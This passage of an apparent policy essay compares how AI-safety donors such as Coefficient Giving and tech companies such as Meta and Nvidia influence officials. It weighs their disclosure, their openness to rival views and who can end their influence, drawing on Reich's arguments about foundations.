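| Do officials also hear from people who disagree with the funder? | Horizon says it doesn't screen fellows for their views on AI risk, but one donor dominates the field. | Companies chose what congressional aides saw on their trip to Austin. |
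| Who can end the influence? | A senator can dismiss a fellow. Only the donors can stop the grants. | A senator can refuse to meet a lobbyist. Only the company's leaders and shareholders can stop the lobbying. |

Neither side does well on disclosure, and the law requires much of what they do disclose. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a good test of either side's commitment to openness. Coefficient Giving's voluntary database counts in its favour, though the database has gaps.

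Disclosing a conflict of interest lets officials allow for it, though the conflict remains. A staffer who knows that Nvidia sells chips to China can treat the company's advice on export controls with some caution. That is harder with a think-tank report if the staffer doesn't know that its funder owns shares in an AI company.

Openness to rival views may be the hardest standard for safety donors to meet. In his 2013 essay, Reich argued that foundations can be good for democracy because different donors support different ideas, including unpopular ones. That argument depends on having many donors. Coefficient Giving alone supplies more than half of AI safety funding, so a group that loses its support may have few other funders to turn to. Reich also points out that grantees rarely criticise the foundations they depend on. He suggests that foundations let outside experts or their own grantees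 review their strategies.

Researchers could check for capture directly by looking at what the recipients publish. If a think tank has sometimes opposed its funder's preferred policy and kept its funding, that is better evidence of independence than a written policy on independence. The same check would work for think tanks funded by Google or Meta, if the gifts are public.

Outsiders can't easily remove the people who provide the money. Voters can't stop Moskovitz from making grants or Meta from lobbying. Meta's shareholders can't necessarily stop it either, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Reich wants a time limit on foundations, perhaps 100 years, but that would make little difference to AI policy now. Tuna says she and Moskovitz are close to giving at a rate that would use up their fortune, so their influence may end well before any such limit, while a company has no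 comparable end date.

Officials have more control over the influence that reaches their own offices. They can end a fellowship, refuse a trip or ask for a second opinion, but only if they know who is paying. A senator who thinks a report is independent, for example, has no reason to look for another one. This is why the first question in the table matters most.
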